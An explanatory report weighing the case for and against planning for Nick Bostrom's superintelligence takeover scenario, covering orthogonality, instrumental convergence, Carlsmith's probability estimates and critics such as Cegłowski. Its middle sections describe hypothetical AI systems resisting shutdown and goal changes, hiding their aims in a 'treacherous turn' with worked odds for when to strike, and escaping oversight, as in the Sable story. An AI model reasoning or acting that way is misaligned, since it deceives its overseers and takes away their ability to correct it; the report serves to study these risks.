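# Whether to plan for Nick Bostrom's superintelligence scenario: the case for it, the case against it, and where the two sides part

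## What Bostrom's scenario is, and what planning for it means

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what could happen if people built a machine far more capable than themselves. He argued that such a machine would be very hard to control and that, with the wrong goals, it could take over the world and leave humanity dead or powerless. He wanted people to work on the problem before anyone built the machine. Readers have disagreed ever since about whether governments, companies and researchers should plan for this danger, or whether it is speculation that distracts from more pressing matters.

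Bostrom grew up in Sweden and has a background in philosophy, physics, computational neuroscience and mathematical logic. When the book came out, he was a professor at Oxford and directed the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre he had founded about a decade earlier. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile, Khatchadourian (2015) called him arguably the leading philosopher of transhumanism, a movement that hopes to overcome ageing, death and other human limits through technology. Bostrom therefore also hoped for a great deal from the advanced AI he warned about, including an end to disease.

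### What counts as a superintelligence

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the best human minds "in practically every field", including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. His 2014 book defines it in almost the same way, as an intellect that far exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Andy Fitch quotes that definition in *Letter from Utopia*, an interview with Bostrom about the book.

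Both definitions are hard to meet. In 2003 Bostrom ruled out Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten the world chess champion, because it was clever in only one narrow field. He also ruled out companies and the scientific community, which do things that no individual could but are too loosely joined to count as one intellect. In many fields they also do worse than a single person. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". By the same standard, a machine that outdid every mathematician but could not run a small business would not qualify.

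The definition of superintelligence includes social skill but not kindness. In the interview with Fitch, Bostrom separated two things people call empathy: understanding what others think and feel, and caring about it. He expected a sufficiently advanced AI to understand people, but to care about them only if its designers managed to build that in.

### What the book set out to do

Bostrom told Fitch that he had three aims. The first was to draw attention to the idea that success in AI research might be the most important event in human history and might carry an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. The second was to break the problem of control into smaller problems that researchers could work on. The third was to give people a more realistic picture of the long-term future so that they could set priorities better.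 By the time of the interview, he thought he had achieved the first.

According to *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage's (2015) review of the book in the journal *Futures*, Bostrom first surveys the routes to superintelligence, including genetic enhancement, computer emulation of human brains, and networks of people and machines, and judges AI the most plausible. He then argues that the default outcome is likely to be catastrophic, and finally examines ways to avoid it. He gave no date, but thought that human-level machine intelligence had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century and some chance of arriving much sooner or much later.

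Few of the book's ideas were new. Khatchadourian credits Bostrom with bringing the rigour of analytic philosophy to a disorderly body of thought from the margins of academia. Brundage thought the book's achievement was refuting what Bostrom calls the "null hypothesis", that people can safely ignore the future risks of AI for now. Brundage also found the closing chapters abstract and of little help to readers who wanted to know what to do next.

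### The scenario, step by step

The 2003 paper gives the well-known example of a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. This example can illustrate the whole scenario, which Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 8* (2014), a chapter summary for an online reading group, divides into four phases.

Researchers first build an AI with roughly human abilities, and it becomes increasingly useful for improving AI. At some point it contributes more to its own improvement than its makers do. Each version is better than the last at designing the next, so its abilities climb quickly. Bostrom and others call this rapid rise an intelligence explosion. In 2003 Bostrom suggested that going from human level to superintelligence might take days rather than years. In the book he was more guarded. He could not exclude a slow rise, but he asked readers to take a fast or moderate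 one seriously.

By now the machine can work out that if its makers knew where its plans led, they would switch it off or change its goal, and fewer paperclips would be made. So it behaves well, prepares in secret and, if it needs to, escapes their control. Once nobody can stop it, it acts in the open. It may kill people at the start to remove opposition. Then it turns whatever it can reach into paperclips, and since nobody can change its goal, the result is permanent. The machine doesn't hate people, but they use resources that could go into paperclips, and they might interfere.

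To get that far, the machine would need unusual abilities. Grace lists the six that Bostrom thought mattered most: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. Bostrom called these "superpowers" and said an AI has one only if its skill substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation put together. It would not need all six at the start, because an AI that was very good at AI research could use that skill to acquire the others.

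### The terms of the argument

Later sections examine whether any of this is likely. The argument has a vocabulary of its own, which both sides use.

The **orthogonality thesis** is the claim that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) takes intelligence to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so a brilliant machine could, without contradiction, have counting grains of sand as its only goal. The thesis is only about what is possible, and leaves open which goals are likely and how hard it would be to give a machine the goals its makers choose.

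**Instrumental convergence** is the claim that agents with very different final goals will have the same intermediate ones. Whatever its goal, a machine can do more to achieve it if it continues to exist and keeps that goal. More resources and better technology help with almost any goal. Bostrom allowed for exceptions. For example, an agent might deliberately change its own goals so that others could trust it to keep a bargain.

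A **treacherous turn** happens when an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes once it is strong enough to succeed. The good behaviour may be genuine at first. In one of the book's examples, an AI with the goal of making its sponsor happy is helpful for years, until it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve this goal better.

A **decisive strategic advantage** is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate the world completely. In the reading group's discussion of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), readers argued over whether Cortés and Pizarro had one when they overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires with a few hundred men each. One reader thought they did, while others pointed to the diseases the Spaniards carried and the local rebels who joined them.

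**Misalignment** is a difference between the goals an AI system pursues and the goals its makers intended. It can happen when the system follows an instruction too literally. Brundage repeats a hypothetical example from Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's, in which an AI told to keep people safe and happy seals everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips.

### Three outcomes

People who argue about "AI taking over" often have different endings in mind.

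One possible outcome is extinction. In the interview with Fitch, Bostrom compares it to the fate of the Neanderthals and *Homo floresiensis*, human relatives that he says our species wiped out.

Another is permanent subjugation, in which people survive but never again decide anything important. The usual comparison is with living animals such as gorillas, which still exist, but in the numbers and places that people leave to them. The Oxford Martin School (2014), which announced the book, said that the fate of many species now depends more on humans than on the animals themselves, and that humanity's fate would come to depend on the machine in the same way.

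The last is a gradual loss of influence in which no machine seizes anything. Companies, governments and individuals hand over one decision after another because the AI decides faster or better, and after some decades they cannot take the decisions back. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a review of the scientific evidence by more than 100 experts, covers something close to this. According to heise's news article on the review, *AI Safety Report 2026*, it classes threats to human autonomy as a systemic risk, along with the effects of AI on jobs.

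In this report, Bostrom's scenario means that a superintelligence with goals unlike ours gains decisive power and permanently takes control from humanity, which can end in extinction or subjugation. A gradual loss of human influence would also be an existential risk if it became permanent, but it needs no secret plan, no sudden strike and perhaps no superintelligence. An argument against one scenario may therefore not apply to the other. For example, showing that no AI project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world would considerably weaken the case for Bostrom's scenario but barely affect the case for a gradual loss of influence.

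Bostrom's scenario also differs from two related ideas, human takeover and loss of control. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, lists "human takeover" separately from AI takeover. In a human takeover, whoever controls a superintelligence uses it to rule everyone else. The system does what those people want, so the problem isn't misalignment. Loss of control, the term official documents tend to use, covers any situation in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and regaining control is very costly or impossible. Bostrom's scenario is the extreme case, but a system well short of superintelligence could also cause a loss of control, and official definitions differ in how severe the result must be.

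### From the margins to government documents

The book, a dense work of philosophy, reached the *New York Times* best-seller list. Elon Musk and Bill Gates recommended it, and the moral philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit thought it important. AI researchers were much less enthusiastic. Khatchadourian reported that many prominent ones found Bostrom's basic views implausible or a distraction from the technology's near-term benefits and moral problems. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex". Another researcher compared the worry to a fear of overpopulation on Mars. Jaron Lanier, a technology writer and Microsoft researcher, thought the whole thing was really religion. Private donors funded research on AI safety. Musk gave $10 million, of which, Brundage noted, $1.5 million was to go to a centre under Bostrom.

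By 2026 governments were writing about loss of control themselves, though this did not mean they believed in Bostrom's scenario. The countries at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, had commissioned the report series to which Bengio and colleagues contributed, and 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated an adviser to the 2026 edition. That edition discusses AI systems that evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist attempts to shut them down, but it cautions that experts disagree widely about the likelihood, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI require developers to assess and reduce such risks. In September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary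 accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### Three meanings of planning

In 2003 Bostrom wrote that the consequences of superintelligence were so large that even a small probability of it would justify serious thought. He never claimed that it had to be near to deserve attention. His reasoning relies on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. But "serious thought" can lead to quite different kinds of action.

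Most of the book concerns prevention, meaning research done before a superintelligence exists into how to give it goals that people can live with or how to keep it under control. Humanity's one advantage, according to the Oxford Martin School's announcement, is that "we get to make the first move". Bostrom looked, for instance, at "oracles", AIs that would only answer questions, and Brundage reports that most of the intuitively appealing safeguards proved surprisingly dangerous on inspection. Research of this kind now has international agendas. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has sections on assessing the risk of losing control, specifying what a system is for, and verifying that it works as specified.

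Contingency planning means deciding in advance what to watch for, who will act, and with what means if prevention fails and a specified event occurs. A government might decide which signs would show that an AI had copied itself out of its developer's computers, who may order a data centre to shut down, and whom to call abroad. How useful such a plan is depends heavily on how the event unfolds. The government would have something to respond to if the AI needed months to gain power and made visible mistakes on the way, but it might never use the plan if the AI hid its aims until nobody could stop it.

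The most drastic course is to slow the development of advanced AI or to ban it. Bostrom's book contains a mild version, the principle of differential technological development, which calls for holding back dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speeding up those that reduce it. Brundage found this hard to disagree with but difficult to apply, since Bostrom offered little guidance on which technologies to slow or how.

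A person can accept one of these and reject another. Someone who thinks the scenario very improbable may still want emergency plans, because they cost far less than a ban and would help with lesser accidents. Someone who expects a treacherous turn may see little use in emergency plans and want all effort to go into research, or may lose hope in the research and want a ban. In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blog Astral Codex Ten describes a similar split among people who all take the danger seriously. Most people who work on AI safety put the chance of catastrophe at perhaps 5, 15 or 30 percent and look for the least bad incremental measures. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the oldest organisation in the field, wants development to stop. Bostrom belongs to neither camp. In a 2026 paper, he treats the risk as real but favours no more than a brief delay.

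## The case that a superintelligent AI could take control from humanity

The argument for Bostrom's scenario has five premises. The first three closely follow the wording of *The Problem* (2024), a statement of views by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The last two state Bostrom's own ideas in the same form.

1. AI has no ceiling at the human level. Researchers who can build a machine as capable as a person will soon be able to build one far more capable. If they can't, there will be no superintelligence, though very large numbers of human-level machines might still be dangerous.
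2. A superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals. It will make plans and carry them out, as the head of a company does. A machine that only answered questions would have no aims of its own, and the danger would come from the people using it.
3. Its goals are very likely to be the wrong ones. If its makers could reliably give it the goals they intended, it would use its power for their purposes, and people would have to worry about the makers instead.
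4. Most wrong goals give a superintelligence a reason to take power from people. Without this premise, a misaligned AI is a defective product. It might do great harm, but it would not resist repair.
5. It can take that power before people notice and stop it. Otherwise its makers will see a failed attempt and have a chance to respond.

If all five are true, people lose control to a machine that has no reason to give it back.

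Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, reduce the argument to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then describe four ways humanity might survive. AI may never become powerful enough to be a threat, either because the science proves too hard or because humanity bans the research. If an AI does become that powerful, it may happen to have goals that don't lead it to harm people, or people may be able to reliably detect and disable any system that aims to harm them.

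How people should prepare depends on whether they are counting on a ban or on detection. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI in 2030 that could destroy a small city. A safety technology stops it, so nobody feels any need to halt research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Someone who hopes for a ban should therefore plan to turn early accidents into political support for one, while someone who relies on detection should try to prevent every accident. Cappelen and colleagues do not conclude that people should let accidents happen, since preventing one also prevents the harm it would have done.

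### Why great intelligence need not bring good goals

Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis to counter the common expectation that a very intelligent machine would also be wise, and so would see for itself that killing people is wrong. He takes intelligence to be skill at finding means to ends, and a good method of finding means works for any end. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who was then an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) that a program built to lose at chess will get better at losing as it becomes more intelligent, rather than start trying to win.

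Bostrom found support in the philosopher David Hume, who held that a belief moves someone to act only when combined with a desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every moral truth and not act on any of them. Bostrom's argument does not depend on Hume, because even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, a machine might have other desires strong enough to override them, or it might become extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs.

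Bostrom also allows that some goals may be irrational. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit: a man who cares about his future pain as anyone would, unless it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be superb at planning, which is the ability that makes an agent powerful.

The thesis is hard to deny in this form, mainly because it is such a modest claim. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version by arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially any goal could exist, both as theoretical models too impractical to build and as physically possible machines. But even if intelligence and good goals are separable in principle, they could still go together in practice, a point Carlsmith credits to the philosopher David Chalmers.

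The third premise therefore needs a further argument about how people build AI. In 2012 Bostrom thought it was probably easier, technically, to build a machine that values only the digits of pi than one that values human welfare. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, make a more recent argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to Kraus's review in the online magazine *Lawfare*, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), they base it on the fact that engineers grow modern AI systems instead of designing them line by line. Engineers arrange billions of numbers in a repetitive structure, and a fairly simple algorithm adjusts those numbers over months of training on trillions of words. The finished numbers determine how the system behaves, but nobody can predict what it will do by reading them.

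Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training a system to succeed at difficult tasks also trains it to want things, in the sense in which a chess program wants to win. Its trainers cannot choose exactly what it wants. Evolution favoured ancestors who survived and reproduced, yet their descendants crave ice cream. Similarly, training that rewards helpful and honest answers could produce a system with strange goals that lead to dangerous behaviour only in new surroundings. Kraus replies that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, run tests and make changes.

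### From one arbitrary goal to a conflict with people

The fourth premise depends on instrumental convergence, which can be derived from one example, a machine whose only final goal is to calculate as many decimal places of pi as possible.

A machine whose goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible can calculate more if it is still running next year, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. If its programmers changed its goal to proving theorems, it would keep running but calculate no more digits. Judged by its current goal, that is about as bad as being switched off, so it also has a reason to prevent the change. More chips, more electricity and better algorithms would all let it calculate more digits, so it has a reason to acquire them. The same reasoning would apply equally well to a machine whose goal was to cure cancer, because none of it depends on facts about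 pi.

Bostrom thinks that for a program, keeping its goal matters even more than surviving. A program can copy itself, and a copy with the same goal will pursue it just as well as the original.

Giving an AI a modest goal may not reduce the risk much. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, there is still a tiny chance that it has miscounted or that one is defective, so it keeps checking. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if the machine has no better use for its resources and loses nothing by acquiring more, it will go on acquiring them to check more thoroughly.

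Bostrom names several limits to this reasoning. It applies only to goals that extend some way into the future. An agent will not gather resources if doing so uses up more than it gains, or improve abilities it has no use for. A sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. Bostrom also admits that other superintelligences would complicate matters in ways nobody yet understands. The reasoning shows only that power would be useful to the machine. A takeover follows only if the extra power is also worth the risk of trying to get it, and critics attack the argument at this point.

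### Why it would hide its aims

Some invented numbers show how a machine might weigh that risk. Suppose the machine calculates a trillion digits a year for its owners, who will retire it in ten years. If it cooperated until then, it would produce 10 trillion digits. If it seized the world's computers, it would produce 1,000 trillion. If it tried to seize them and failed, its owners would shut it down at once and it would produce none.

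With a 5 percent chance of success, an attempt is worth 5 percent of 1,000 trillion digits, or 50 trillion, which is more than the machine would get by cooperating for ten years. But if the machine expects to be much more capable in two years, with a 90 percent chance of success, waiting is worth about 900 trillion, provided nobody discovers its plans in the meantime. So it waits and does its job well, because poor work or open disobedience might lead its owners to look more closely. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. The owners can learn very little from the machine's good behaviour, since a machine that shared their goals would behave the same way.

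If the owners instead planned to replace the machine next month, it would have almost nothing to lose and might make an attempt to take control that was 95 percent likely to fail. A failed attempt would give the owners a clear warning. If its chances were below 1 percent and it expected no improvement, an immediate attempt would be worth less to it than ten years of cooperation. It would cooperate at first, but it would have less to lose by trying as its retirement approached. How much warning people get therefore depends on how long AI systems expect to stay in service and how fast their abilities grow.

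Carlsmith notes that the machine might keep behaving well long after its release, until something improved its chances of taking control, such as disorder caused by other AI systems. He is less sure that such deception would be common. A system would have to care about the fairly distant future, stand to gain from release, and fool people looking for exactly this behaviour.

### How a lead in ability becomes a lead in power

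Part of the case for the fifth premise rests on physical differences between brains and computers. Nerve cells fire at most hundreds of times a second, while computer chips run at around two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times faster. Signals in the brain travel at hundreds of metres a second, while light, which can carry signals between computers, travels at up to 300 million. The skull limits the size of the brain, but a computer can fill a warehouse. Carlsmith, who takes these comparisons from Bostrom's book, adds that people can copy and edit an AI much more easily than a brain. A company with one AI as good as its best engineer could therefore soon have thousands of copies.

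MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that AI would not need all of these advantages, because several of them would each be enough to put it well ahead. MIRI's favourite precedent is the board game Go. Within about a year, programs went from never winning a match against any professional to never losing one against the best. One program, AlphaGo Zero, taught itself in three days to play better than any human. But Go has fixed rules, and a program can practise against itself without dealing with the outside world.

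Intelligence alone does not give a machine factories or soldiers. Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about how an AI called Sable could gain that kind of power. As Kraus retells it, Sable steals the numbers that make up its own mind and runs a copy that nobody monitors. It gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Later it makes itself far more intelligent and invents microscopic factories that can build copies of themselves. Sable uses what it has at each stage to get something it lacks. Stolen access lets it escape supervision, and better technology eventually lets it do without human workers. Kraus points out that people could stop Sable at every stage, for instance with tighter security at the laboratories.

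Some writers think that the first country to build a superintelligence could dominate all the others. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that if the machine escaped that country's control, it might itself become the dominant power. Anyone who believes that a superintelligence would give a country such dominance already accepts that the machine would be powerful enough to take control from that country.

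Carlsmith finds the usual comparison with gorillas and other apes suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no influence over how humans evolved, while people can shape the machines they build.

### Carlsmith's six probabilities

Most defenders of the argument leave its probability vague. Carlsmith broke it into six claims about the period up to 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones are true. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could do with power over people.

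| Claim, by 2070 | Probability if the earlier claims are true | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
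| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 percent. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 percent.

The two lowest of the six figures, both 40 percent, are for the third and fifth claims. On the third, Carlsmith thought that training strongly against any visible grab for power might help a lot, and that companies would have reasons not to release systems they didn't trust. On the fifth, he argued that a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is still far short of the end of human control. He gave the fourth claim a higher figure because he expected many developers to be involved, some of them careless, and was pessimistic about international cooperation.

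The total is very sensitive to these judgments. Raising both of the 40 percent figures to 60 brings it to 11.6 percent. Doubts about the first two claims were largely about whether anyone would be able to build such systems, or want to. A reader who now considers both claims certain and keeps the other four figures gets 9.9 percent. Carlsmith's own lowest and highest values gave totals of about 1 percent and about 40 percent, and he said his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent with his mood.

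He also had more general doubts. The scenario struck him as "a very specific way things could go", and such predictions are usually wrong. Most of the people he discussed it with were friends and colleagues who already worried about AI. His 5 percent estimate is best read as a careful record of one person's judgment, useful mainly because someone who disagrees can show where.

### One chain or many routes

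Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a single chain of events gives the right answer if every probability is right. Critics of the method think that in practice it makes disasters look too unlikely.

People rarely give any claim a probability close to 100 percent, so an argument looks weaker the more steps someone divides it into. Ten steps at 90 percent each multiply to about 35 percent. Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened when they judge a later one. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, for example, regulators and companies have already failed and are more likely to fail again.

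A single chain also covers only one route to catastrophe. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith agrees, and therefore calls his figures lower bounds. If there were three independent routes, each with a 5 percent probability of catastrophe, the chance of escaping all three would be 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86 percent, which leaves about a 14 percent chance of catastrophe.

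In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares (2021) agreed that the risk was at least 5 percent but called that number much too low. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, posted under the name So8res (2022), he argued that survival, rather than catastrophe, requires a long chain of successes. A responsible developer must have enough time, researchers must see every lethal problem far enough ahead to solve it, and managers under great pressure must be able to tell a real solution from a false one. If survival took six independent successes, each 80 percent likely, humanity would have a 26 percent chance of surviving. Soares put the probability of ruin within our lifetimes above 90 percent.

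*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes Carlsmith's model from Soares's. Carlsmith's is conjunctive, because six conditions must all hold for catastrophe to occur. Soares's is disjunctive, because any one of several failures is enough to cause catastrophe.

Soares's version is open to the same complaint in reverse. A civilisation competent enough to solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the others, so multiplying the chances of success makes survival look too unlikely. Soares concedes this, but replies that the common factor is humanity's general competence, and that the American government's response to Covid gave him little confidence in it. A reader who posts as titotal found a bigger gap in the argument, which is that Soares assumes an early rogue AI would defeat humanity without listing this as a premise.

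Cappelen and colleagues treat their four ways of surviving as layers of protection and multiply the chances that each layer fails. The same argument gives very different probabilities of doom depending on the chances assigned to the layers. If each layer has a 50 percent chance of working when the ones before it have failed, the probability of doom is 6.25 percent. It rises to about 66 percent if each layer has a 10 percent chance of working, and falls to 0.01 percent if each has a 90 percent chance. Carlsmith and Soares disagree mainly about what happens if nobody does anything exceptional. Carlsmith expects ordinary caution, testing and regulation to catch many of the problems, while Soares expects them to fail.

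### The claim that there is only one attempt

Yudkowsky and Soares expect ordinary caution to fail because it relies on learning from accidents, as engineers do when a bridge collapses. People can test an AI, watch it fail and try again while it is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction. Once it is strong enough to do either, the methods that keep it safe must work the first time under these new conditions, because nobody will be left in a position to fix them. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude in their book that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

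Testing harder beforehand does not remove the difficulty, they argue, because an AI being tested does not yet have the power to take control. An online supplement to the book compares such testing to finding out whether a colleague would make a safe dictator. You could make him pretend dictator of a small town and see how he behaves. But he would know that the townspeople could still beat him up, and commanding a real army would tempt him in very different ways.

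*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) explains the idea through engineering failures. The designers of the Viking 1 lander knew that nobody could repair it on Mars, so they made it able to receive new software by radio. In 1982 an update meant to help the battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander never received another message, so the mistake could not be corrected. Ten years later NASA launched the Mars Observer, drawing on experience from earlier probes, and lost contact three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel vapour had leaked and built up over eleven months in space, under conditions that no test on the ground had fully reproduced.

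Several researchers have objected that people will learn a lot before the critical moment. In the discussion under *Irretrievability*, a commenter collected examples from Carlsmith and from the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Sam Marks. Marks had suggested that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are any good at it, which would give researchers some chances to improve their methods. Yudkowsky's defenders answered that he had never denied this, but doubts that people will learn enough. Kraus asks why there should be a clean break between AI that is weak enough to study and AI that is too strong to stop. If ability rises gradually, each generation of AI could help make the next one safe. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* replies that gradual progress does not help at the point where AI becomes too strong to stop, because before it people can observe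 their failures and after it "failure kills the observer".

If a takeover is permanent, then by definition people cannot try again after one, and the only way to deny this is to deny that a takeover could happen at all. *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) ties the phrase to the first moment, "if there is one", when AI systems could kill or disempower everybody if they tried. But having only one attempt does not mean that it will probably fail. Viking 1 also had only one chance to land, and it landed and worked for six years. Another of Yudkowsky's examples is the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the German army went round in 1940. A reader pointed out that Germany had only one attempt as well, and that its plan succeeded. The examples show that serious people can prepare for a problem and still fail, but they don't show how much of what researchers learn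 from weaker AI systems will carry over to stronger ones.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, an emergency plan would help only against AI systems still too weak to defeat humanity, and any safeguard against a superintelligence must be ready before it exists.

### What the case does not need

None of the five premises involves consciousness, though critics sometimes reject the argument because machines have no feelings. When Yudkowsky and Soares write that a chess program "wants" to win, they mean that it defends its pieces, sets traps and takes the openings its opponent leaves. Bostrom avoided the word "drive" for a similar reason. He observed that people fill in tax returns because it saves them trouble with their other plans, though hardly anyone feels a drive to do it.

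The case also doesn't require malice, as the paperclip example showed, or some of the more dramatic parts of Bostrom's scenario. Carlsmith's version requires no sudden jump in ability and no single dominant AI, since his fifth claim adds up the power gained by many different systems. Cappelen and colleagues think that even superintelligence may be unnecessary. Millions of AI systems with roughly human abilities, in charge of much of the economy and many weapons, could come into conflict with people and win.

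A person can accept the case for preparing without being certain that AI will take control. Carlsmith thought a 5 percent risk "disturbingly substantive". Soares thinks the chance is large, so he says he is not asking people to worry about a small chance of an enormous loss.

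## The case for dismissing the scenario

In October 2016 Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer who founded the bookmarking website Pinboard, gave a talk against Bostrom's book at a web conference in Zagreb. He published the text, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016), on his website, Idle Words, and Boing Boing retold it in *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026). The talk is full of jokes, but Cegłowski starts with a fair account of the argument he attacks.

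Cegłowski finds six premises in Bostrom's argument. The first is that thinking minds exist, so they are possible. The second is that the brain is ordinary matter, so a machine could in principle do what a brain does. The third is that physics doesn't limit intelligence to the human level, just as it doesn't limit speed to a cheetah's. The fourth is that computers can still become far smaller and faster. The fifth is that an electronic mind would work at electronic speed and wouldn't have to relearn what it knew after each redesign. The sixth is that it would want to improve itself, whatever its goals. If all six hold, the result is an intelligence explosion. Carlsmith's version of the argument doesn't depend on an explosion, so some of Cegłowski's objections don't apply to it.

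### Intelligence, influence and motives

Cegłowski objects that nobody can define intelligence except by pointing at people. The word may mean humanlike reasoning in one place and skill at designing AI in another, and without a definition nobody knows whether a machine's intelligence could keep increasing. He suggests that anything much cleverer than a person might sink into despair. Bostrom's definition avoids part of this problem because it refers to performance in particular fields. A machine that did better science and made better plans than any human could be dangerous even if no single scale of intelligence existed. The objection is stronger against the idea that a machine would rise rapidly up such a scale.

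Cegłowski also doubts that intelligence brings influence. Stephen Hawking could study his cat for years, but he could not talk it into its carrier if it refused to go. Cegłowski chose Hawking because an AI on a server, having no body, could not use physical force either. Einstein could use force, but his cat could still have resisted. Organised groups can fail too, as Australian soldiers did in the 1930s when they went after emus in trucks with machine guns and the emus scattered and survived.

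A cleverer party can clearly lose a particular contest. But people do get most cats to the vet, and people decide how much land to leave to cats and emus. Bostrom's machine would also have advantages that Hawking lacked, since it could copy itself and wait for a better moment.

Cegłowski thinks complex minds probably have complex motives. He suggests that a machine able to discuss Shakespeare might write poems about paperclips instead of turning the universe into them. The cleverest person he ever met was a roommate who lay around playing World of Warcraft. The roommate is a fair counterexample to the idea that every intelligent agent wants to improve itself, but a poor guide to what companies will build. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, expects developers to build systems with considerable independence, such as personal assistants,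 trading systems and military robots, because they sell. A company would retrain a system that did nothing all day. A machine with many complicated motives might also still want more resources for some of them.

One of Cegłowski's objections supports the other side. He says people can't even build a secure webcam, so they have no hope of writing moral rules that survive thousands of rounds of self-modification. Yudkowsky and Soares are just as pessimistic about human engineering, and conclude that nobody should build a superintelligence.

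A better objection is that much of what looks like one person's intelligence belongs to a whole civilisation. Cegłowski illustrates this with *Gilligan's Island*, the television comedy in which a brilliant professor and his fellow castaways never manage to build a boat. He says that Intel's best chip designers, stranded on an island, would need centuries to make a microchip. A machine with an internet connection would not be isolated like that, but at first it would depend on human workers for electricity and chips, which would give people some power over it.

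### Ridicule, religion and the outside view

Cegłowski also argues that one can reject the scenario without answering its arguments. Suppose people in robes come to your door and announce that a UFO will arrive in two years. You can question them about their evidence, which he calls the inside view, and after an hour they may have convinced you. Or you can take the outside view and notice that they live in a remote compound and speak in unison. He cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who as a young man believed every crackpot history he read, until he noticed that they contradicted one another and realized he could not trust his own feeling of being convinced.

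Cegłowski thinks belief in superintelligence looks like a new religion from the outside. People who don't believe in God imagine building something that knows everything, can do anything, and will either make them immortal or turn out to be the Devil. They say they must act now and need money. He also says that multiplying tiny probabilities by trillions of future lives convinces believers that nothing else matters, including malaria and war, and that the belief leads rich men to see themselves as superheroes.

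The comparison with religion may explain why a mistaken idea would spread, but people could attach the same feelings to a real danger. The outside view is more useful to a reader who can't judge the arguments directly, because long chains of abstract reasoning that reach extraordinary conclusions usually contain a mistake. Carlsmith had a similar doubt about his own estimate. But the outside view also depends on who is raising the alarm. In 2016 Cegłowski could point to a few billionaires and their admirers. Ten years later, governments have commissioned scientists to study loss of control, though the people raising the alarm also include executives who benefit when their products sound powerful.

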